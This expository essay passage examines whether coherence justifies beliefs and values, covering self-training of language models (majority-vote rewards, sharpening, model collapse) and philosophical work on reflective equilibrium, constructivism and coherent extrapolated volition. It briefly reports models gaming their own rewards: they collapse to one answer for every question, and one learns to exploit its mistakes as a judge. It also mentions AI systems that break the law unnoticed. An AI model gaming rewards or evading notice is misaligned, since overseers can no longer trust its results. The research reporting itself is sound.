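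The oddest result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, the science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. One final answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues measured style rather than correctness. They call the setup lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, in this case one style spread to all the questions, although it was a poor choice for most of them.

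### The head start that truth needs

If coherence is probability under a prior, the most coherent answers could belong to a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so most answers that contradict that text start with a low probability. The model needn't be right about everything. Their condition is that the correct set of answers must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model:

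−log₂ P(correct answers) < average of −log₂ P(answers drawn from the model)

If this condition fails, they accept that the process may settle on a coherent falsehood. They also warn that there is no limit to how much accuracy can drop when the questions are unrelated to the training examples. The condition probably fails for the poems about the sun that Wen and colleagues used.

The correct answers are the most coherent set only if their description length is shorter than that of every rival set, so being shorter than average is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that a model gives the correct answers to a list of questions a joint probability of 0.3. It gives 0.4 to a set that repeats popular misconceptions, and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among 300 other sets. The average description length is 4.0 bits. The correct set takes only 1.7 bits, well below average, but the misconceptions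 take 1.3 bits and are therefore more coherent. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect simple unsupervised methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, partly because people's mistaken beliefs can be consistent and prominent too.

The condition resembles Lewis's requirement that reports have some initial credibility before their agreement can count. Qiu and colleagues say that their method amplifies a model's existing tendency towards truth and doesn't create one. But Lewis required each report to have some credibility, while their condition applies to the whole set. Suppose that a person uses mayonnaise on both foods. The original prior gives each correct answer a probability of 0.3, slightly below the 1/3 for a random guess among three sauces. The correct pair also has a probability of 0.3, compared with 1/9 for a random pair. As with Huemer's two witnesses, the information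 is in the relation between the answers, and here it came from the training text.

Without labels, a learner can check only half of the condition. It can estimate the average description length by drawing sets of answers from the model and measuring them, but it can't measure the description length of the correct answers without knowing what they are. If it used its own most coherent answers instead, it would repeat Roxanne's mistake of checking a fuel gauge against its own readings. The test would be worthless, because the most probable set always has a shorter description than the average, whether or not it is true.

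Qiu and colleagues suggest ways to make the condition more likely to hold, such as using a small, well-understood model as the prior for a larger one. They also recommend stopping the process when accuracy starts to fall, which requires measuring accuracy. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where nobody would have the labels needed to measure it. Someone who had correct answers to 50 random questions could compare the description length of those answers with the average for the model's own answers to the same questions, but they could also just count how many the model got right.

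## Repeated learning from a system's own estimates

Many computer systems learn in a loop. They make estimates, learn from those estimates, and use what they have learned to make the next ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, has relied on such loops for decades. The system estimates the value of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Waiting to see all the future rewards would take too long, so it updates its estimate as soon as it reaches the next situation:

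new V(s) = r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the system's own estimate for the next situation, and γ is the discount, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. In practice, systems usually move their estimate only part of the way to the new figure. Researchers call this bootstrapping, but it differs from Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge because a reward enters the calculation at every step.

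### Two rooms and a reward

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between rooms A and B. It gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves A and 0 each time it leaves B, and the discount is 0.9. Its estimates are consistent if

V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × V(B)

V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × V(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(A) = 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so V(B) is about 4.74. The robot's estimates converge to these values whatever they are at the start. If its first estimate for both rooms is 100, one round of updates gives 91 and 90. Each round reduces the errors by a tenth, and after 100 rounds both values are correct to within 0.003.

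So the robot can start with estimates that are all badly wrong and correct them by comparing them with one another, as long as it also receives the rewards. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, because any two values are consistent with some pair of rewards. Values of 100 and −100, for example, would fit rewards of 190 and −190. If the rewards for the two rooms were swapped, the consistent values would be swapped too. A robot with a faulty reward sensor would therefore end up with consistent but wrong estimates.

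With no rewards and no discount (γ = 1), the equations require only that V(A) = V(B). The robot could then value both rooms at 0, 7 or a million, and further updates would not change those values.

### Sharpening

Self-training often uses no external reward. A language model answers some questions, selects or scores its own answers, and trains on the result. Huang and colleagues' premise that this can't create new information comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that anything computed from a model alone can't contain more information about the truth than the model already did.

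Researchers nevertheless observe improvements, which Huang and colleagues explain as "sharpening", in which training concentrates a model's probability on the answers it already rates most highly. This can help because a model doesn't always give its own most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "about" 60 percent of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways. The rest of the time, it answers "exactly 12". Choosing the most probable word at each step produces an answer that starts with "about" and has a probability of 20 percent, although "exactly 12" has a probability of 40 percent.

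Finding the most probable long answer can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. One method of sharpening is therefore to sample many answers to each question, keep the most probable, and train the model to give it. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step with 50 samples per question on seven models and six tasks. Selecting answers this way often produced more correct answers than choosing the most probable word at each step. In one model they examined, correct solutions to competition maths problems tended to be more probable than incorrect ones.

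Computation can make knowledge usable without adding any information about the world. A mathematical proof adds nothing to what the axioms already imply, but nobody can rely on the theorem until someone has found the proof. Likewise, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but finding those factors takes longer.

A valid proof from true axioms guarantees a true theorem, but sharpening offers no such guarantee, because it makes the answers a model rates highest more frequent whether they are correct or popular misconceptions. Sharpening also depends on the model sometimes producing the good answer. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 39 percent chance of appearing among 50 samples, but one with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear.

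### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can also select among its own answers by judging which are correct. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the resulting improvement, called the generation-verification gap. In the simplest case, this gap is the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time. It approves 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, so it approves half of all its answers, and 64 percent of those are right. The gap between the accuracy of its approved answers and its overall accuracy is 24 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the model also approved 80 percent of its wrong answers. As with Roxanne's gauge, approval is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers are less likely than right ones to be approved.

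The size of the gap depends on the task. On factual questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for every model they tested, even though the largest answered about 41 percent of the questions correctly. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. One of these models solved 9 percent of the puzzles, and 26 percent of the solutions it approved were correct.

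Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues had models approve solutions to school maths problems and then trained the models on the approved solutions, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large sample of answers to a problem was less likely to include a correct one. Some of the early improvement came only from the models learning to write answers in the required format.

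*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this levelling off with two equations. The equations relate a model's uncertainty about a typical answer to its uncertainty about the best of several answers, as chosen by the model itself. Both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap between them, so progress slows as the gap closes. For example, suppose the first falls twice as fast as the second and the gap starts at 0.4. If the gap closes completely, the first will have fallen by 0.8, and the model can improve no further.

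The equations fit the measurements well, but they describe uncertainty, and a model can become more certain of wrong answers. Accuracy did rise in these experiments. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, went from 30 to 45 percent on the competition problems it trained on. Adding solutions from a stronger model raised this only to 46 percent. For a small Llama model, the outside solutions improved accuracy by about three points on the competition problems but lowered it by nearly one point on school maths. Outside information therefore does not always help, especially if its source is hardly more accurate than the learner.

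### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also judge its answers by majority vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving each response a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise, and repeated the process with the updated model. ICM, by contrast, searches for coherent labels without changing the model that scores them.

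Zuo and colleagues trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, without giving it any answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, but its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell slightly. In another experiment, a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest of five groups of maths problems but only 17 on the hardest. The researchers conclude that the method fails when a model knows too little about a task.

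At the start, the majority answer was right on only 37 percent of the AIME questions, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers varied so much. If the majority answer is wrong, a response that gives a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward, 0. But a high percentage of correct rewards can be misleading. When every response to a question is wrong, the correct rewards only discourage some wrong answers, and training encourages another wrong answer.

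Some of the improvement may also have had little to do with the votes. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that earlier researchers found that random or even incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones.

Suppose a model is rewarded for giving the answer most common among its own responses, and training on one question has no effect on the others. On 70 percent of questions, 60 percent of its responses give the right answer. On the other 30 percent of questions, half of its responses give the same wrong answer, 30 percent give the right one, and the rest are scattered. Training then makes the model unanimous on every question.

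| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that match the majority | 57% | 100% |
| Responses that are right | 51% | 70% |
| Questions on which the majority is right | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that ten responses include the right answer, where the majority is wrong | 97% | 0% |

After training, individual responses are much more accurate, which helps anyone who asks the model a question only once. But the majority answer is right no more often than before. On 30 percent of the questions, the model now gives the same wrong answer every time, though it sometimes gave the right one before training. A narrow majority also used to be a weak sign that the answer might be wrong, and training has removed that sign.

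He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that if the same answer wins every vote in this process and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is right. In their model, each update can multiply the odds of the winning answer by at most a fixed number. Suppose this number is 2 and every update reaches the limit. A wrong answer that starts with even odds will have odds of 1,024 to 1 after ten updates, while a right answer that started at 30 percent will have fallen to 0.06 percent. Ten independent witnesses could justify a change this large, but these ten updates relied only on the model's own votes.

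He and colleagues also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's most probable answer was right. The answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

### The same answer to every question

Real training can end much worse than the example, because a model doesn't learn each answer separately. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority rewards on three collections of maths problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training. On two of the collections, majority rewards worked about as well as rewards based on the correct answers.

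On the third, a collection of about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought training was going very well. When the researchers read the model's responses, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that answers "7" to every question gets the highest possible reward because its answers always agree.

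He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. Some models collapsed into very short answers and others into repetition. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three models trained with majority rewards. A variant that used rephrased questions remained stable.

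Collapse is less likely when a model trains on a small set of questions. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. They suggest that a model can settle on answers to a few dozen questions individually, with little change to its general behaviour. This would also help explain why Zuo and colleagues succeeded with AIME, which had only 30 questions.

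Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. This worked well, but it is an external check.
- They took all the majority votes before training began, so the model couldn't influence later votes. Training became more stable and worked about as well.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself.

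Whether a model can learn from its own estimates also depends on its earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models, which were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, could improve on maths and science with rewards based on their own outputs, but Llama models couldn't. One Llama model succeeded after the researchers gave it more mathematical text and examples of worked reasoning, both of which added outside information.

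### How wrong votes can help

Training on one question can also improve the answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model came to give the same wrong answers every time, but it did better on other tests.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies them to the model together. With the usual number of questions, the changes from any one question account for less than 1 percent of the total effect on the model's answer to that question. If the right votes all push the model in a similar direction and the wrong ones push it in unrelated directions, the errors largely cancel out. If each question pushes the model by one unit, 100 pushes in the same direction add up to 100 units, while 100 pushes in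 unrelated directions add up to about 10. With 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 and about 100.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by giving some responses the wrong reward. When they chose up to 30 percent of the responses at random, the average direction of training hardly changed. But when they chose 31 percent by a single rule based on length, training pushed the model slightly away from where correct rewards would have taken it. The length-based errors resemble those of witnesses who share a stereotype, rather than those of witnesses who make unrelated mistakes.

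In the experiment with majority rewards, the errors were mostly unrelated. Among 66 difficult test problems that the majority had answered wrongly, the majority was right on 13 after 20 training steps, about three times as many as chance variation would explain. So the model may still get some of the 30 percent of questions in the table right. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the model already had the relevant information and training on other questions made it easier to use.

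Correct labels still worked better. On 500 maths problems, training with majority rewards raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training with correct labels raised it to 84.5 percent. The runs were short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to do worst where errors are shared across many questions, as with widespread misconceptions. But they had to compare the votes with correct answers to measure whether errors were shared. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework exists for determining when majority-vote labels are reliable.

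### Training on generated data

"Model collapse" usually refers to what happens when each generation of models trains on text or images produced by the previous one, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the outputs have little of the variety of the original data. Researchers sometimes also use the term for a different problem, the failure of majority rewards.

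Rare content can disappear by chance, even when no majority reward penalises rare answers. Suppose one sentence in a thousand is about an unusual bird, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model generates a thousand sentences for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the bird. A successor that learns only from those sentences will then never mention it either.

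In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse can be avoided by keeping the original data. When they added each generation's outputs to the existing collection instead of replacing it, errors no longer grew without limit. In the example, the original sentence about the bird would remain in the collection, though as a shrinking share of it. Keeping real data preserves information that the loop would otherwise lose, but it doesn't add anything new. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how far these findings apply to reinforcement learning.

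### Loops with an external check

A model that learns from its own answers can gain information if something else determines which answers are right. A proof checker can test each step of a mathematical proof, and running a program can show whether it gives the required results. He et al. argue that such checks don't become less reliable as the model changes, unlike rewards based on the model's own confidence.

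The difference is large even if the rest of the training is the same. One example is the questions on which 30 percent of responses were right and 50 percent gave the same wrong answer, again assuming that each update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

| Updates | Right answer, with majority rewards | Right answer, with an external check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 46% |
| 3 | 7% | 77% |
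| 10 | 0.06% | 99.8% |

A system can also combine votes with an external check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can win a larger share of the vote in each round, and how checking answers with a tool can overturn it.

Some checks are less independent than they look. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded each model according to its own judgments of its solutions. This worked much better than rewarding confidence, and one model's accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80. They present this as an example of an external reward because arithmetic is easy to check, but the model did the checking, so the result depended on its ability to do simple sums. For a while, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own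 mistakes as a judge, though their accuracy later recovered.

Even a perfect check can only choose among the answers a model produces. If the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand, 64 attempts have only a 6 percent chance of including it, and otherwise there is nothing to reward. People also have to choose the right thing to check. A program can pass ten tests and fail on the next input. A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what its author intended.

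## Can coherence justify values?

We can test an answer by running a program and a fuel gauge by using a dipstick, but it is less clear how we could test whether someone's values are wrong. Coherent beliefs can be false because the world doesn't depend on them. If nothing outside people's values determines which values are correct, coherence might justify values even though it can't justify beliefs.

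Philosophers call a view of this kind constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists hold that there are truths about what we ought to do, and that an idealised process of deliberation, choice or agreement in some sense determines them. In Sharon Street's version, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. This suggests an argument that the isolation objection doesn't apply to values:

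1. The isolation objection is that a coherent system may fail to match the facts it is about. It has force only if those facts don't depend on the system.
2. No facts about what is valuable, or about what people have reason to do, are independent of the attitudes of those who value things.
3. What a person has reason to do depends on which of her value judgments withstand scrutiny from the rest.
4. A value judgment that withstands this scrutiny is therefore correct for her, and there is no further fact that it could fail to match.

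The first premise seems right. A chess federation can't be wrong about the rules of its own tournaments the way an astronomer can be wrong about Mars.

Realists reject the second premise. They hold that at least some facts about value are independent of everyone's attitudes, so a coherent set of values can be as isolated as Magic Feldman's beliefs about basketball. Street's main argument against them is that natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched the independent moral facts. She compares people who trust their own values to people who assume they have won a lottery.

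*Moral lottery* (2011), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, replies that the comparison assumes all possible value systems are about equally likely to be true. We give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how lotteries work. We have no similar reason to consider "suffering is bad" and "counting blades of grass is the highest good" equally likely. This is a good reply to the argument about odds, but it makes the realist's confidence depend on a prior. Someone with very different values could favour their own in the same way, and neither they nor the realist has an external check.

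### Whose judgments, and which ones

The third premise is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but doesn't know that flying is the only way to do so. Street says that by Ann's own standards she has a reason to fly, and that this follows simply from what it is to value something.

Selim Berker objects in a course handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), that a further step is needed to conclude that Ann really has this reason. If Ann judges that *Bob* must get to Rome immediately, then in her view Bob has a reason to fly, but he may have no such reason. To say that Ann's judgments settle what reasons she has, but not what reasons Bob has, is to make a claim about reasons that doesn't follow from the meaning of "valuing".

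Conflicting judgments are harder to handle. In one example, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to the judgment that Beth holds more strongly and that is more central to her web of values. That is sensible, but Berker points out that it relies on another substantive assumption about what matters.

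Coherence also doesn't help when neither of two conflicting judgments is deeper. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that they ought to choose soup over salad and that they ought to choose salad over soup. On Street's account, a person who is fully aware of this conflict hasn't really made either judgment. The constructivist then seems to have to say that this person has no reason to eat either, although both would make a good lunch.

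Even if constructivism is true, Beth can't find out about the peanuts by making her values more coherent. She needs information about the chili. At most, coherence among her values could settle what she should aim for.

### Adjusting principles and judgments

The best-known method of making values coherent is to revise general principles and judgments about cases until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. The method began in logic, when Nelson Goodman asked in the 1950s how anyone could justify the rules of inference. He answered that people give up a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later used the method to justify his theory of justice and gave it its name (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*).

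The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as the views a person actually holds, whether about particular cases or more general matters, and principles as candidates for representing those views systematically.

Suppose Nadia starts with the principle that lying is always wrong, along with three judgments. She thinks it is wrong to lie to a buyer about a car's brakes, right to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and acceptable to exaggerate an insurance claim because insurers are rich.

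The principle conflicts with her judgment about the murderer. She is surer of the judgment, so she changes the principle to "Lying is wrong unless it prevents serious harm". This fits two of her judgments but implies that exaggerating the insurance claim is wrong. She considers adding an exception for lies to the rich, but then she could lie to a wealthy buyer about the brakes, which she is certain would be wrong. So she keeps the new principle and gives up her judgment about the insurance claim, and her views now agree.

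This is a *narrow* equilibrium, because Nadia has compared only her own judgments and the principles that come closest to them. To reach a *wide* one, she would also have to consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and relevant beliefs from fields such as psychology and economics. She might learn, for example, that insurers recover the cost of false claims by charging other customers more. That would support her revision, but someone had to learn it by studying insurers.

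### Credence without credibility

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that the method starts from judgments that people happen to believe. He argued that making beliefs more coherent doesn't make them better justified unless some of them are credible for another reason. C. I. Lewis placed the same condition on witnesses and memories. Brandt also stressed how much moral beliefs depend on culture. If Nadia had grown up somewhere else, she might have started with other judgments, and the method would have made those coherent instead.

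Rawls had tried to exclude unreliable judgments by asking people to start from their *considered* judgments, which don't include those they make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This would exclude Nadia's view of insurance if she had a claim to file. But people can hold terrible views calmly and with nothing to gain.

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgments include the view that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. If he applies the method of reflective equilibrium flawlessly and his other views fit this one, he may still hold it at the end. It is very hard to believe that he would then be justified. A defender can require the initial judgments to be reasonable, but Kelly and McGrath answer that whatever makes them reasonable would then be the most interesting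 part of the justification, and that the method doesn't explain what it is.

Some defenders agree with Brandt's objection and accept the extra requirement. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, develop an account close to Catherine Elgin's, in which equilibrium requires more than a coherent position and some commitments must have credibility that doesn't come from coherence.

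Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide equilibrium, thought Brandt's comparison with observation was unfair. People can explain why observations are credible only because they have theories of perception, which took a long time to develop and relied on observations. Moral philosophers may simply not have an equivalent theory yet. Daniels is right that demanding a complete theory at the start would be unreasonable. But observations had a practical advantage long before anyone could explain their reliability, because they often surprised people who had coherent theories. It is less clear that moral judgments do this independently of a person's upbringing.

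T. M. Scanlon argues that the method has no real alternative, since anyone who rejects it has to rely on some considered judgments to do so. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) also argues that critics who call the method "a high-minded brand of navel-gazing" have misunderstood it. Scanlon's point resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that we have to use reasoning to examine reasoning. Scanlon's argument is a good reason to use the method, but the killer in Kelly and McGrath's example has the same reason to use it.

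### The ideally coherent Caligula

A constructivist can instead say that the killer is right about his own reasons. The usual example is an ideally coherent Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard discussed in 1999. This Caligula values torturing people, makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and has no conflicting values. Street accepts that he has reason to torture.

Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, deny that such a person could exist. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain values, including respect for human dignity. If they are right, coherence would settle a great deal about values, because everyone would have to reach some of the same conclusions. Street follows David Hume in holding that being an agent does not commit anyone to particular values. Realists can agree with her that Caligula is possible, but they say he is wrong.

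*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog series on one of Street's articles, reports four replies she makes to those who find repugnant her conclusion that a fully coherent Caligula could have a reason to torture. First, real people are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for this. Second, his having such a reason might seem less strange if we managed to imagine him in full detail. Third, his reasons aren't ours, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be entitled to stop him.

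The last two replies show that Street can oppose Caligula as firmly as any realist, but they don't allow her to say that he has made a mistake, as many people want to. The reply about actual human beings is probably true, but like Elgin's point about the patient who thinks he is Napoleon, it depends on facts about people, not on what coherence requires.

Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher whom Street was answering, held that torture would be wrong whatever anyone thought about it. If this judgment withstands scrutiny in light of his other judgments, constructivism seems to imply that realism is correct. Street replies that it wouldn't, because on reflection Dworkin would have to accept her argument about evolution. This is a strong prediction, given that she thinks fully coherent people can disagree about torture, and her reply works only if the realist's answer about the odds fails.

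The coherence of a person's values also depends on whether they have to fit together over time. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain except when it will occur on a future Tuesday. On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he is happy to schedule an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) notes that Street describes the stages of such a person's life as effectively at war with each other. His preferences might be coherent on each day but not over the week. We can call him incoherent only if we treat Monday's and Tuesday's preferences as parts of one system.

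### Weights and starting points

Computer models of reflective equilibrium make it possible to test how much depends on such choices. In the model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, introduced, a person has a set of commitments and a theory. The person chooses the theory that best suits the current commitments, then adjusts the commitments to suit the theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Three values guide the choices:

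- *Account* is how well the theory fits the current commitments.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how close the current commitments are to the initial ones.

Each value has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. DebateLab@KIT's page about the model, *computational philosophy projects*, reports a proof that the process always reaches a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. But which fixed point it reaches depends on the weights.

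In a simplified version, Nadia judges ten cases of lying and condemns all of them except the lie to the murderer. If her principle contradicts one of her ten current judgments, account falls from 1 to 0.99. If she adds a second principle, systematicity falls by the same amount, and if she changes one initial judgment, faithfulness does too. In the last two columns, the weights are in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

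| Nadia's final position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never lie"; she changes her mind about the murderer | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9990 | 0.9945 |
| "Never lie" plus a principle for saving lives; she keeps all ten judgments | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9945 | 0.9990 |
| "Never lie"; she keeps all ten judgments despite the conflict | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.9965 | 0.9965 |

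If systematicity has the largest weight, Nadia first chooses the simpler theory, then gives up the judgment that conflicts with it, and concludes that she should tell the murderer the truth. If faithfulness has the largest weight, she adds the second principle and keeps her judgment. In this example, the best position sacrifices whichever value has the smallest weight.

The ten judgments don't determine the weights. Nadia could choose the weights by asking which conclusion about the murderer is more plausible, but then she would be using a moral judgment to set the standard for her moral judgments. David Lewis did something similar when he rejected Carnap's measure of accuracy because it favoured a method he thought unreasonable.

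The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose Victor begins with the opposite of each of Nadia's judgments, so that he approves of every lie except the one to the murderer. With the first set of weights, he concludes that lying is always acceptable, and his final score is exactly the same as Nadia's, 0.9990. Reducing the weight of faithfulness to zero wouldn't make them agree, because each would still begin by choosing the theory closest to their own initial judgments. Their equal scores give no reason to prefer one position to the other. Contrast-Consistent Search has the same limitation, since a probe and its reverse have the same loss.

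Beisbart and colleagues argue that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. A later technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested how well four versions of the model reach consistency and the best available score, using many weights and starting points. Consistency and the best available score are useful standards, but Victor can meet them as well as Nadia can.

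Discussion may not remove the differences. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every individual was guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how people deliberated, convergence on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly difficult.

Finn Dellsén's *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) uses probability instead of the three weights. On this account, a person in reflective equilibrium accepts exactly what follows from the most comprehensive theory that they consider more probable than any equally comprehensive rival. Dellsén shows that the accepted claims are logically consistent and include everything they imply.

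Suppose someone has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three such theories of morality. They would accept everything the first implies while thinking it 60 percent likely to be false. Another person, with credences of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, would accept the second theory. Both are in equilibrium, but a small difference in their credences may lead them to disagree about many cases. The choice of weights is now a choice of prior, much as it was when Qiu and colleagues defined coherence as joint probability under a pretrained model.

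### Preferences that lose money

Economists and decision theorists have a more exact standard of coherence for values, which they apply to preferences. Suppose Carl prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. Starting with an apple, he pays a cent to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for an apple. He now has an apple again and three cents less, and he is willing to make the same trades again.

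This is a money pump argument, the equivalent for preferences of the Dutch book argument for credences. It is meant to show that preferences should be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

The money pump argument constrains the structure of preferences but not their content. Carl can escape the pump by reversing any one of his three preferences. His favourite fruit will then be the apple, the banana or the cherry, depending on which preference he reverses, and the argument gives him no reason to choose one of these rankings over another. Reversing every preference in a transitive ranking also leaves it transitive. A consistent preference for more torture over less is therefore as hard to exploit as the opposite preference, so the ideally coherent Caligula is in no danger from money pumps.

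Even the structural constraint needs some assumptions about content. Carl might say that an apple he gets by trading is better than one he already had, because he enjoys trading. In that case, he has paid three cents for entertainment. If people can distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, almost any behaviour will count as consistent. To accuse Carl of inconsistency, we have to assume that some differences between outcomes aren't worth caring about.

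John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences satisfy several axioms, including transitivity, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. That means we can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" for the stronger claim that any agent we can't represent this way is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one.

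Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents will suffer losses if they violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes only agents that satisfy the axioms. Thornley's main target is the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

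Suppose Dana can't rank a job as a doctor against a job as a musician. She isn't indifferent, because raising the doctor's salary by $100 wouldn't make her prefer it. She might exchange the better-paid doctor's job for the musician's job, and then exchange that for the doctor's job without the extra $100, which is worse than what she started with. She can avoid this loss, even though her preferences remain incomplete, by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

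One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* wrote that Thornley needed a more compelling argument against completeness and against other ways of building coherence arguments. Others objected to his definition, since people also use "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in a certain way. Thornley seems right about the strong claim, but results of this narrower kind can still be true. Even if the strong claim were true, it would not rule out a coherent agent with values like Caligula's.

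### What people would want

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed using the agreement among people's values to decide what a very powerful AI should do. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that the system would work out what people would want on reflection, so that its designers can avoid programming a particular moral theory into it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help him would give him box B. The full proposal extends this to the wishes we would have if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the system would predict these wishes for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge.

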